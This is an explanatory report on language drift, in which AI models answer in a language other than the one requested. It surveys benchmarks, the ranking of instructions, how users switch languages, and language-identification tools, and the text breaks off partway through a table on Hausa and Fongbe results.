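# Language drift: why AI models answer in a related language nobody asked for, and how to measure and prevent it

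## What it means for a model to answer in the wrong language

Language drift is an error in which an AI language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes all or part of an answer in a different language from the one the user wants. For example, someone in Lahore might ask a chatbot, in English, how to plan meals during Ramadan, add "answer in Urdu", and get a sensible, fluent reply in Arabic. Urdu is the target language, the language the answer should be in given the instruction and the conversation. Arabic is the destination language, the language the drifted answer ended up in.

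How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ*, Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues (2024) asked six openly available models 200 simple questions in each of 137 languages and measured language fidelity, the share of answers given in the language of the question. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 21.4%. *UrduBench* (2026) reported 98.8% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems in Urdu. These figures are not comparable, since the MultiQ average includes dozens of languages that hardly any model handles well. Still, even a small model can now answer a plain request in Urdu without switching languages.

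### How a model ends up in a language

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, sometimes a single character. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | prompt, answer so far)

Software then draws one token from the more likely candidates, a step called sampling, and appends it to the answer, and the model computes the next distribution. Sampling usually combines two cut-offs. "Top-k" keeps only the k most probable tokens, and "top-p" keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

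Nothing in this loop locks the model into one language. Its vocabulary contains Urdu, Arabic and English tokens, and the instruction "answer in Urdu" only makes some of them more probable, as does the rest of the prompt. A name, place, topic or quoted line can act as a cue, which is anything, apart from the instruction, that points to a language.

If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a foreign token, the chance of at least one in a 500-token answer would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, because a foreign token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts later tokens.

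Random sampling explains only some cases of drift. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the positions where answers by Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched to another language. In 56.74% of cases, the wrong-language token was the most probable one, so a system that always chose the top candidate would have switched too. Yet a token in the right language was among the three most probable in 99.29% of cases.

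Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what users ask. English makes up much of the data in both stages. A researcher interviewed in KU Explorer (2023), a Khalifa University publication, gave the common explanation that models learn mostly from the internet, where most of the content people reach through search engines is probably English. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of people who mix four languages when they talk to a chatbot, cites a strong correlation between how well a model performs in a language and that language's share of the pretraining text. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that models instruction-tuned mainly on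 English drifted more than others.

But the share of English cannot be the whole explanation. Holtermann and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, which its makers described as English-only, answered in the language of the question 62.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for Qwen1.5, which was advertised as multilingual.

### Script and language

Urdu looks like Arabic on the page because it uses a Perso-Arabic script, an extended form of the Arabic alphabet. Kurdish, Pashto, Sindhi and Uyghur use this kind of script too, and all four are covered in *PALI* (2023), a test set for telling languages with similar scripts apart. But in ancestry and grammar, Urdu is far from Arabic and very close to Hindi, which is written in a different script, Devanagari. An answer can therefore change language without changing alphabet, as in the Ramadan case. It can also keep the same words but write them in another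 alphabet.

Dictation software can get the language right but the script wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that Qwen's speech recogniser wrote 17 of 20 Urdu recordings mostly in Devanagari, although the testers had selected Urdu. Zoom's recogniser, which has no Urdu setting, wrote 19 of 20 in Latin letters. Someone who reads only the Urdu script can't read either transcript, even where every word is correct. Everyday Urdu in Devanagari can also pass for Hindi, which makes it hard to tell whether the script or the language is wrong.

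### What counts as drift

Drift can affect a whole answer, a line or a single word. Marchisio and colleagues, whose Language Confusion Benchmark is used in much of the later work, give the example of a model that receives an Arabic prompt. It may respond entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or put an English word into an Arabic sentence. Drift can also affect part of a word. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot users who mix Korean and English, reports a Korean spelling of Arnold Schwarzenegger's name with the Latin letters "eneg" in the middle. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports Latin, Devanagari, Chinese-type and Cyrillic characters in Urdu stories, sometimes inside an otherwise Urdu word.

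How often a model answers in the wrong language also depends on the kind of request. In a monolingual request, the user writes in the language they want back, as when someone writes in Urdu and expects an Urdu answer without naming the language. In a cross-lingual request, the user writes in one language and asks for an answer in another, as when the user in Lahore writes in English and asks for Urdu. Cross-lingual requests are harder for models, even though the user names the language. In tests by Marchisio and colleagues, the best overall performer kept every line in the right language in 99.3% of monolingual answers and 95.4% of cross-lingual ones.

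A foreign word is not always an error, because bilingual people mix languages on purpose, including when they talk to chatbots. Linguists call this code-switching. For example, one prompt in the study by Oh and colleagues asks in English why one should do warm-up sets before the main exercise, but with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. Its grammar is English, so its readers expected an English answer. Marchisio and colleagues chose the word "confusion" to distinguish errors from this kind of natural mixing.

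Speakers of closely related languages can mix them so routinely that the mixing shapes the training data. Many people in Ukraine speak surzhyk, which can be Ukrainian with some Russian words, particularly nouns. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) found that Russian names made up 41% of the occurrences of dish names in the Ukrainian part of mC4, a large collection of web text. A model trained on such text could well write a Russian dish name in a Ukrainian recipe, as a human cook might.

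Loanwords and technical terms raise a similar difficulty. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) separates answers that switch entirely to English from answers in the target language that keep English for labels such as "Step 1", technical vocabulary or function names. Few users would object to an English function name, but "Step 1" in a Ukrainian solution is more doubtful, and the paper notes that some models do translate it. No rule for separating acceptable English from drift is neutral. *TLPO* (2026), which tests a training method against drift in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, uses two rules. One doesn't penalize English words, and the stricter one counts every English word as confusion.

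Quotations are easier to classify. An Urdu answer about Ramadan can quote a verse of the Quran in Arabic and explain it in Urdu without drifting, but it has drifted if the explanation is also in Arabic.

### Where drifted answers end up

The languages a model drifts into fall into four groups: English, a larger relative of the target language, a language with cultural or religious ties to the topic, and the language the user supposedly speaks. Those other than English can often be called related languages, as long as the relationship is specified, because they can be linked to the target, the topic or the user by descent, script, region, culture or religion.

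Models that answer in the wrong language often answer in English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) needed special prompts in each language for its experiments, because Llama and Mistral models often answered non-English questions in English. Models can also drift into other languages. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 that gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove particular information from a model. Llama 2, a model built around English, did not do this after the same kind of treatment.

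Models often answer questions in smaller languages in a larger, related language. Holtermann and colleagues saw models answer Maithili and Bhojpuri questions in Hindi, Javanese ones in Indonesian, Malay ones in Indonesian, Galician ones mostly in Portuguese and Luxembourgish ones mostly in German. Hindi and Indonesian together made up 20.4% of the Qwen model's answers that were neither in English nor in the language of the question. The researchers suggest that these two serve as "fallback" languages for a wider area, which fits the pattern, although they did not test it. Shared descent does not explain every case. Croatian questions mostly drew answers in Italian, which is spoken across the Adriatic but is not a Slavic language. Depending on the model, between 55% and 69% of the other-language answers stayed within the family of the question's language, but almost half the languages tested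 were Indo-European, so much of that overlap would occur by chance.

The best example of a cultural tie comes from the Urdu stories. Adeeba and colleagues gave three models 31 titles each with the instruction "Write a 2000-word Urdu story in a Pakistani cultural context". Characters began to speak Punjabi in some of the stories by DeepSeek-3.1, but in none by GPT-5.1 or Qwen-3-Max. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek conflates Pakistani identity with Punjabi, the country's majority regional language. That is plausible, but they did not run the same titles without the Pakistani setting, so they cannot show that the setting caused the switch. The switch could also reflect that Punjabi is related to Urdu and spoken in the same region. Human authors sometimes let characters from Punjab speak Punjabi in Urdu fiction, so a little of it might have passed as style if the prompt had not asked for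 Urdu. A religious tie, such as the one between a question about Ramadan and Arabic, could work in the same way, but this is still conjecture.

In the remaining group, the model answers in what it treats as the user's own language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Spanish, apparently because they treated it as the user's first language.

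One case can fit several groups, so you can't tell why a model switched languages from the language it switched to by itself. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a procedure for checking software that reads text aloud, describes systems that receive Pashto text and speak Urdu, Dari, Arabic or English. Dari is related to Pashto and is also spoken in Afghanistan. Arabic is linked to Pashto by religion, and its script is the basis of Pashto's. The Ramadan answer is just as ambiguous, because Arabic is the language of the Quran, looks like Urdu in writing, and could be a wrong guess at the user's mother tongue.

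### The names for the problem

Before chatbots were common, machine translation systems sometimes produced a different language from the one requested. Researchers called this "off-target translation", a usage that Oh and colleagues trace to work by Zhang and others in 2020. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists two other names from those years, "accidental translation" and "source language hallucinations". The second refers to models that learned a task in one language and reverted to that language when doing the task in another.

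Marchisio and colleagues introduced the term "language confusion" in 2024, and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses it for answers in a language other than the one requested. Definitions vary slightly, and the differences sometimes matter. Chen and colleagues call text confused when it is in neither the desired language nor one that suits the context. The unlearning paper defines confusion as a query in one language drawing a response in another, which, taken literally, would include every correct answer to a cross-lingual request.

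"Language drift" is the broader term, and it has two meanings. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it for wrong-language output from models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, and this report uses it in that sense. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses it for how far a model's written reasoning has moved away from human language during reinforcement learning. That paper measures drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's text and human text. A model could drift far in this second sense while writing only in English. The paper describes it as unclear how far mixing languages counts as drift under its definition.

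### What it costs the reader

People mind getting an answer in the wrong language even when they can read both languages. Oh and colleagues asked native Korean speakers and native English speakers, each with at least a basic grasp of the other language, how serious a wrong-language answer would be. For over 92% of the prompts, they rated it "Uncomfortable", meaning they would specify the language next time, or "Critical", meaning they would reject the answer and ask again.

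An answer in the wrong language is useless to someone who cannot read that language. The work on retrieved documents found that many drifted answers were still correct in meaning, so a test that scores only the content would pass them even though this reader could not use them. The reader also cannot check the answer for errors, and may not even realise what has gone wrong. The Pashto speech systems, for example, seem broken when they are in fact producing another language.

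The harm depends on the pair of languages. A Luxembourgish speaker who gets German can usually read it, but the text is no use for a Luxembourgish newsletter. Partial drift can do damage even when only one word is foreign, for instance if it is the word for "not" in a set of medical instructions. A shared script can briefly hide the problem. Many Urdu speakers have learned to recite the Quran, so the user in Lahore may be able to read the whole Arabic answer aloud without understanding what it says about meals.

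## Deciding which language the answer should be in

Before calling an answer drift, a tester has to know which language it should have been in. In the Ramadan example this was easy, because the user asked for Urdu. But suppose the same user then asks in English how much water to drink before dawn, and doesn't name a language. An answer in either language would make sense, because the user asked for Urdu a minute ago but wrote the new question in English.

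Most people who mix languages don't say which language they want the answer in. When Oh and colleagues looked at 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, they found that the user specified the language of the answer in only 45 (about 13%), and many of those were translation requests.

When the user hasn't clearly requested a language, the signals about which one to use can conflict. The user may have given an earlier instruction, or the system prompt (the app developer's standing instructions to the model, which users usually can't see) may contain one. The latest message may be in a different language from the earlier conversation. The app may also pass on the user's location, and the way someone writes gives hints about their first language.

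### A ranking to settle before testing

Some of these signals are instructions, and the others are only evidence of what the user probably wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. When instructions conflict, it ranks developers above users and, at the same level, later instructions above earlier ones. It gives no authority to quoted text, images, retrieved documents or the model's own earlier answers. If a pasted web page contains an instruction to write in Arabic, that instruction therefore doesn't change which language the answer should be in.

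Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also generally favours the developer, and lets developers stop users from changing the answer's language. In one example, the system prompt reads "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and the user writes in French. The developer may have wanted English in every case, or may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. If the rest of the prompt doesn't show which was meant, Anthropic suggests the model might answer formally in both languages. A test that accepts only one language would mark half of that answer as drift.

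A tester can use the following order to choose the target language for each prompt, and should write that language down before running any model. A tester who has already seen a fluent answer can too easily find a reason why its language was acceptable.

1. If the system prompt fixes the language of all answers, use that language. If its meaning is unclear, accept more than one.
2. Otherwise, follow the user's most recent instruction about the answer's language, until the user replaces it or moves on to something unrelated.
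3. Without an instruction, look at the task. Someone who wants a text edited or continued expects the language of the text, while someone who wants it explained or summarised expects the language of the request.
4. If the task doesn't settle it, use the language of the latest message. If the message mixes languages, use the one that supplies its grammar.
5. If the latest message has no clear language, for example because it is only "ok", a link or a photo, use the language of the conversation so far.
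6. Use location or presumed background only when there is nothing else to go on, as with a greeting shown before the user has typed anything.

The companies' rules support the top two steps, and Oh and colleagues' study of Korean and English speakers' judgements supports the next two. Ranking the latest message above the rest of the conversation and the user's background is more debatable, and some models and researchers use a different order.

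Under this order, the question about water should get an Urdu answer, but the user may have meant "answer in Urdu" to apply only to the meal plan. A careful tester would accept either Urdu or English and count only a third language as drift.

### When the user switches language

In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested what models do when the latest message is in a different language from the earlier conversation. They took 182 English conversations from MultiChallenge, a test of whether models remember earlier details and instructions, and translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. The conversations had 3 to 19 turns, and only the user's final message changed language. For example, a user asks in Spanish about social problems, gets a list in Spanish, and then asks a follow-up in English. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether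 each answer was in the language of that final message.

The table gives percentages of answers. For the last column, the researchers added the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message."

| Model | English conversation, final message in another language | Conversation in another language, final message in English | Final message in English, with the instruction |
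|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All five models usually followed when a user switched from English to another language. When the user switched to English, GPT-5 nearly always followed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Cohere's Command R+ hardly ever did. Gemini followed less often as conversations grew longer, from 82.4% of the time in the shortest group to 60.9% in the longest. DeepSeek switched to English more often from Chinese and Arabic (60.4% and 64.3%) than from German and Spanish (41.8% and 41.2%).

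Kim and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour "query-following" and that of Claude and Command R+ "context-anchoring", but the second label fits badly. A model that kept to the language of the conversation would have stayed in English when the user switched to German, but Claude switched too 96.7% of the time. In conversations without any English, Claude followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% from Arabic to Spanish, a difference that is unlikely to be deliberate.

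These results come from conversations written in advance, so the earlier "assistant" messages were translations, not the models' own words. The models ran without extended reasoning, and their versions date from August 2024 to November 2025. Newer models, or the same models in smaller languages, may behave differently.

### Policy or inability?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models differ in policy, not in ability. There is good evidence that the models can write the languages. When the whole conversation was in one language, all five models answered in that language every time for English and at least 98.4% of the time for the four others. They also seem to have understood the final message. Claude solved 48.5% of the tasks when the whole conversation was in another language and 49.9% when the last message was in English. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 52.5%, so the claim that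 switching does no harm is a little too strong.

The instruction is a harder test of the idea that Claude is following a policy. If Claude just stayed in the conversation's language by default, a system prompt asking for something else should have overridden that default. But with the instruction, the share of English answers went from 7.7% to 7.1%.

The instruction also changes how to score the answers. Without it, a German answer to an English message is debatable, so 7.7% doesn't measure correctness. With it, English is clearly the target, so about 93% of Claude's answers were drift.

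One possible explanation is that the model can write English but fails to apply a rule that requires it to work out which language to answer in. This is plausible because all five models that Oh and colleagues tested scored almost perfectly when the prompt named the language, while rules for choosing the language had mixed effects. On English questions containing Korean words, such a rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.7% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%.

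Kim and colleagues did not report testing the plain instruction "Answer in English". If Claude followed it, the problem would be in how Claude applies the rule. If Claude still answered in German, the earlier conversation would be outweighing even a direct instruction. Either way, calling the behaviour a policy is misleading if it suggests that a developer can change it just by asking.

### When one message mixes languages

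Oh and colleagues' benchmark, OLA, uses two kinds of mixed prompt. The first is a question that mixes two languages, like the English one about warm-up sets with its Korean phrases. Readers generally expected the answer in the language that supplies the grammar, which linguists call the "matrix language". The second pairs an instruction in one language with a text in the other, such as a Korean question about whether an AI wrote an English passage. The researchers kept only prompts where at least two readers agreed on the expected language, so the benchmark leaves out cases that people find ambiguous.

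Models answered 60.9% to 85.8% of the mixed questions in the expected language, and 57.9% to 68.0% of the prompts that paired an instruction with a text. Most errors on the mixed questions were answers in another language when English was expected. When the grammar was Korean, models answered in Korean over 99% of the time. When the grammar was English, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24.4% of the time, and only 8.8% when the inserted phrases were Chinese. A similar bias appeared with Indonesian, which uses the same alphabet as English, so the bias doesn't require a change of script. This is the reverse of the familiar drift into English, and it resembles Claude's tendency not to return to English in the other study.

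The models seemed to rely on superficial features of the prompt. The more Korean letters a prompt contained, the more often they answered in Korean, and they also tended to answer in the language of the prompt's last word. The question about warm-up sets ends with the Korean word for "exercise", which makes a model more likely to answer in Korean even though the sentence is English.

Asking the models to decide on a language before answering did not reliably help. Over 92% of the answers were in the language the model had chosen, so answers in the wrong language usually came from choosing the wrong language.

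Training helped somewhat. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train OLMo 3.1, an openly available model, on 1,079 pairs of better and worse answers. The model's score rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on English questions with Korean phrases, and from 32.5% to 49.1% on English questions with Chinese phrases, which were not in the training data. But its score fell from 47.9% to 43.8% on English instructions about Korean texts.

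### Whether the user's background should count

A person's location is a poor guide to the language they want. In *Response language uses location rather than matching question*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an assistant that answered English questions in French. The system prompt gave the visitor's location as Montreal but also included the instruction "Always answer in the language of the question". When the developer reduced the prompt to one sentence on location and one on language, GPT-4o-mini answered an English question in German for a user in Switzerland and in French for one in Quebec. Naming English explicitly fixed the problem, and the larger GPT-4o answered in the right language. Rewording the instructions later fixed it for GPT-4o-mini too. This is an anecdote about one app, but it shows that a user's location in the prompt can override an explicit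 language instruction.

The user's command of each language is a better reason to depart from the language of the message. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, built a benchmark called PULSE around this idea. Its rule depends on how well the user knows their second language:

- limited or working knowledge: target = the user's first language
- native-level knowledge: target = the matrix language of the latest question

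In either case the answer may keep some words from the other language, such as *imo*, Korean for "auntie".

Many of PULSE's questions come from OLA, but the two benchmarks can differ on which language the answer should be in. If an English speaker with limited Korean asks a question mostly in Korean, the correct answer is in Korean under OLA but in English under PULSE. The reason for choosing English is the assumption that a long explanation is easier to read in one's first language. That may often be true, but someone who makes the effort to write in Korean may be practising it, and would be annoyed to get English back.

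Jang and colleagues generated conversations in which invented users reveal their language abilities indirectly, for instance by struggling with idioms, then tested two small models, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Both mostly matched the language of the latest question, and the user's abilities had little effect. When the question had Korean grammar and the user was an English speaker with limited Korean, EXAONE chose the target language only 2.0% of the time.

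The overall scores are much higher, at 63.7% to 65.0%, but they reflect the same failure. A model that ignored the user and always answered in the question's language would score two-thirds, because it would be right for all the users with native-level knowledge of both languages and for half of the others.

The researchers trained the models in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to reproduce 27,678 reference answers written in the form the rule prescribes. They then used GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer with the target grammar and some words from the other language scored 1.0, and one entirely in the target language scored 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the user's ability. Answers with the wrong grammar scored 0.1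 to 0.3, and those the program couldn't classify scored 0. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

On new questions from users whose conversations had appeared in training, EXAONE scored 98.4% and Qwen 99.0%. For new users, they scored 85.4% and 86.6%. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which by itself reached 82.8% and 83.9% for new users. Reinforcement learning alone barely helped. The trained models also scored 75.5% and 81.1% on Chinese–English conversations, although they had trained only on Korean and English. Prompting was less effective. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer OpenAI model than those in the other studies, scored 63.2% when it had to infer the user's profile and 78.2% when the prompt supplied it.

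The training has a drawback for fluent bilinguals. In a follow-up experiment with half as much reinforcement-learning data, EXAONE chose the right language only 38.8% of the time for new users who knew both languages at native level and wrote in their second. Answering in the language of the question would have been right every time. Raising these users' share of the data from one-third to two-thirds increased the figure only to 46.8%.

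It is also unclear how far people agree with the rule. Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean–English bilinguals to choose up to two suitable answers from four for each of several invented users. The participants' choices fitted the rule 70.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, since two of the four answers always fitted it. Agreement was 81.4% for users with limited knowledge of their second language and 61.4% for those with native-level knowledge. Korean was every participant's first language, so the survey can't show whether English speakers learning Korean want what the rule gives them.

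In a test of drift, a guess about the user's native language is too weak a reason to override the language they just used. What the user says about their language ability could reasonably change the target, but guessing is riskier. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, apparently answered English prompts in the user's presumed native language.

### Following the latest message or staying put

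The best argument for answering in the language of the latest message is that multilingual people do change languages between messages. The 42 students from Curaçao and Aruba in *Beyond Bilingual* did so, and they rarely mixed languages within a single message. When the topic moved from university life to local food and culture, the share of messages in Spanish or the local creole, Papiamentu/o, rose from 15% to 24%. The researchers conclude that chatbots must follow these changes from turn to turn.

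However, they recorded the languages students wrote in, not the languages students wanted answers in. *Beyond Bilingual* also cites earlier interviews in which people said they avoided languages they didn't expect a chatbot to handle. Some users may write in English only because they think chatbots work better in English.

Staying in the conversation's language makes sense when the switch is incidental, for example when a Spanish speaker pastes an English error message or types a quick English question while working on a Spanish text. But the ranking already covers many such cases, because pasted text doesn't determine the answer's language and an editing task keeps the language of the text.

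In the remaining cases, the model should usually answer in the language of the latest message, because a wrong guess then does less harm. Someone who has just written a question in English can probably read an English answer, even if they would have preferred Spanish. But if the user has handed the phone to a friend who knows only English and the model stays in Spanish, the friend can't read the answer.

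Consistency in the choice of language matters too. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse when the mixing was random or ungrammatical. The experiment tested the bot's own mixing, not its replies to a user's switch, but a model that switches from English when the user does and then doesn't switch back with them is also hard to predict.

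A product can also ask the user whether to switch languages. *The AI now asks before switching languages* (2024), a release note from the software company Unless, describes an assistant that used to switch automatically and now offers a yes-or-no choice. This works well for someone who switches once, but a student in Curaçao who moves between languages throughout a conversation would have to answer the same question at every switch.

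## Identifying the language of an answer

Once the target language is settled, the tester has to identify the language of each answer. Someone who reads both languages can usually tell, but a test may produce thousands of answers, so researchers mostly rely on language identification (LID) software. This software works well on long texts in unrelated languages. It makes many more mistakes with related languages such as Bhojpuri and Hindi, and some models answer Bhojpuri questions in Hindi.

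### How the detectors work

The simplest detector checks only the script. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and most scripts have their own ranges of numbers, so a program can count how many letters in an answer are Devanagari and how many are Arabic. This separates Hindi from Urdu in their usual scripts, but it can't separate Hindi from Marathi or Urdu from Arabic, because the languages in each pair share a script.

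Individual letters can help distinguish Urdu from Arabic. Urdu has letters for "p" and "g" that standard Arabic lacks, so a long text without either is probably not Urdu. But *PALI* warns that letters that look alike can have different codes, depending on the writer's keyboard. A program that looks for particular letters has to convert these variants to a single code first. Script checks are most useful when the model is likely to drift into a language with a different script from the target language, and for catching stray characters inside a word, which are too short for other detectors.

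Many detectors use fastText, a fast text classifier. It breaks a text into words and short sequences of letters. In GlotLID, a fastText detector that Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, trained to recognise 1,665 languages, these sequences are two to five characters long. Each piece has a list of numbers learned in training, and the program averages these lists into one list, v, for the whole text. It then computes a probability for each language l:

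P(l | text) = exp(w_l · v) / Σ_k exp(w_k · v)

Here w_l is a list of numbers learned for language l, and the sum runs over all the languages the detector can identify. Pieces that are common in Urdu and rare elsewhere raise the probability of Urdu. The detector picks the most probable language, or returns "undetermined" if no probability reaches a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold produces fewer wrong labels but leaves more answers unlabeled. That is a reasonable trade in a drift test, as long as people read the unlabeled answers.

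A detector can only return languages on its list. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the fastText detector that had no label for Serbian in Latin letters and labelled such texts Bosnian or Croatian. In a manual check of one large web collection, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. A tester should check that the list includes the target language and every language the model is likely to drift into. Shortening a long list to the plausible languages removes some odd labels, but it also forces text in any unexpected language into one of the remaining labels.

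Lingua, an open-source detector for 75 languages, is designed for short texts. It first applies rules about alphabets and distinctive letters, then compares sequences of one to five characters with statistics for each language. This makes it a good candidate for single lines and short answers, but it covers far fewer languages than GlotLID.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors, not including Lingua, on lines of web text labelled by people who know the languages. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that really are in that language) with recall (the share of texts in that language that get the label). Counting only the languages it covers, GlotLID averaged 96.5% on clean, translated sentences but only 68.6% on the web lines. Chatbot answers are usually tidier than web pages, so GlotLID may score higher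 than 68.6% in a drift test. On the 76 languages that seven of the detectors share, with all the test sets combined, GlotLID came first with 91.6%.

A language model can also identify the language of an answer. On a smaller sample of the same data, GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8% against 93.5%) but scored far lower on African languages (66.6% against 90.6%). The gap on African languages may be exaggerated, because some of the test text came from the Bible, which is also the main training material for many of GlotLID's smaller languages. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.

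The main reason to use a language model as a judge is that it can answer questions a classifier can't, such as whether the Arabic in an Urdu answer is a quotation. But judges can disagree badly about small languages. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), two models scored sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language in Germany. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and mainly measured whether the sentences matched the data they described, with a penalty for the wrong language. On 3,337 of 102,492 sentences, one judge gave a 1 and the other a 5. Upper Sorbian accounted for 79.8% of these cases, though it made up only a quarter of the sentences. In these cases, the judges mostly disagreed about whether a text was in the target language and whether it was proper prose or just copied data. None of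 the human annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, so they were not an ideal standard for deciding which judge was right.

### Words, lines and whole answers

The amount of text a detector gets at a time can completely change the result. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Meta's Llama 3 8B summarise news articles in eight languages. They checked every token by its script, and every line and every whole answer with fastText. The table gives some of the percentages of tokens, lines and answers that these checks found to be in the wrong language.

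| Target language and prompt | Tokens | Lines | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, prompt doesn't name the language | 0.24 | 47.14 | 40.6 |
| Hindi, prompt names the language | 1.67 | 8.59 | 0.40 |
| Korean, prompt names the language | 16.72 | 30.79 | 27.27 |

In the French case, the token check missed almost everything because English and French share an alphabet. The same would happen if a model answered in Arabic instead of Urdu. For languages that share a script, a word-level check needs word lists or a judge fluent in both.

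The Hindi figures show that a whole-answer check can miss drift, since a summary with one English line and several Hindi ones can pass as Hindi overall. But some of the lines flagged by a line-by-line check may be detector errors, because a short line gives fastText little text to classify. It makes sense to run both checks and have someone read the answers where they disagree.

### Why related languages are hard to tell apart

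Most detectors rely on words, endings and spelling habits, which related languages share. In *Automatic Identification of Closely-related Indian Languages*, Kumar, Lahiri and colleagues (2018) compared 10,000 sentences each in Hindi, Braj, Awadhi, Bhojpuri and Magahi. About a quarter of the distinct Bhojpuri words also appeared in the Hindi sentences in the same form. This figure probably understates how similar the texts look, because it counts each word once, however common, and treats the same root with a different ending as a different word.

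A detector trained for just these languages can still do well. Kumar and colleagues' classifier reached 96.5% accuracy using letter sequences and about 79% using whole words, perhaps because letter sequences pick up differences in endings. *Discriminating between Indo-Aryan Languages Using SVM Ensembles* (Ciobanu, Zampieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for the same five languages, whose mistakes were reviewed by two Hindi speakers. About 10% of the misclassified texts had only one to three words. Others were just names, such as that of an institute in New Delhi, and some Bhojpuri and Magahi sentences were very similar or identical to Hindi ones.

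Names also mislead detectors that cover many languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID labelled an English line listing the Champions League, Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo. It labelled the title of a piano quartet by Gabriel Fauré as Afrikaans.

Some texts have no single right label. Fedorova and colleagues had a Norwegian speaker review a set of texts labelled Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 40% were also valid in the other form, Bokmål. In about a fifth of the mistakes they examined on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian parliamentary speeches, nothing in the text clearly marked it as one of the three languages. A drift test should accept any of the valid labels for such texts. If the difference between two varieties doesn't matter to the user, it is simpler to merge them, as Fedorova and colleagues did with Dari and the Persian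 of Iran.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false labels, but it can also miss more text in the target language. On one set of Scandinavian sentences, requiring OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID to agree raised precision for Bokmål from 94.6% with GlotLID alone to 97.2%, but lowered recall from 94.5% to 82.8%. On posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two detectors never agreed.

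For the user in Lahore, a shared script causes less confusion between languages than shared descent and region. *PALI* trained a fastText classifier on 19 languages, most of them written in Perso-Arabic scripts. The classifier scored an F1 of 98% on Arabic and 97% on Urdu, but only 91% on Punjabi and on Saraiki, another language of Pakistan. Urdu was in a group of easily confused languages with Kashmiri, Punjabi, Sindhi and Saraiki. So a detector should usually detect when an Urdu answer turns into Arabic, but it is more likely to miss the Punjabi dialogue in an Urdu story.

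### The Hausa and Fongbe study

In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked two commercial models for texts in Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has at least 80 million speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe has about 2 million in Benin. The prompts were in English, and a system prompt required answers in the target language. Each model answered 25 prompts per type of task in each language. The table shows the percentage of answers that GlotLID identified as being in the target language.

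| Task | Hausa, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hausa, GPT-4o Mini | Fongbe, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fongbe, GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 92 | 100 | 60 | 48 |
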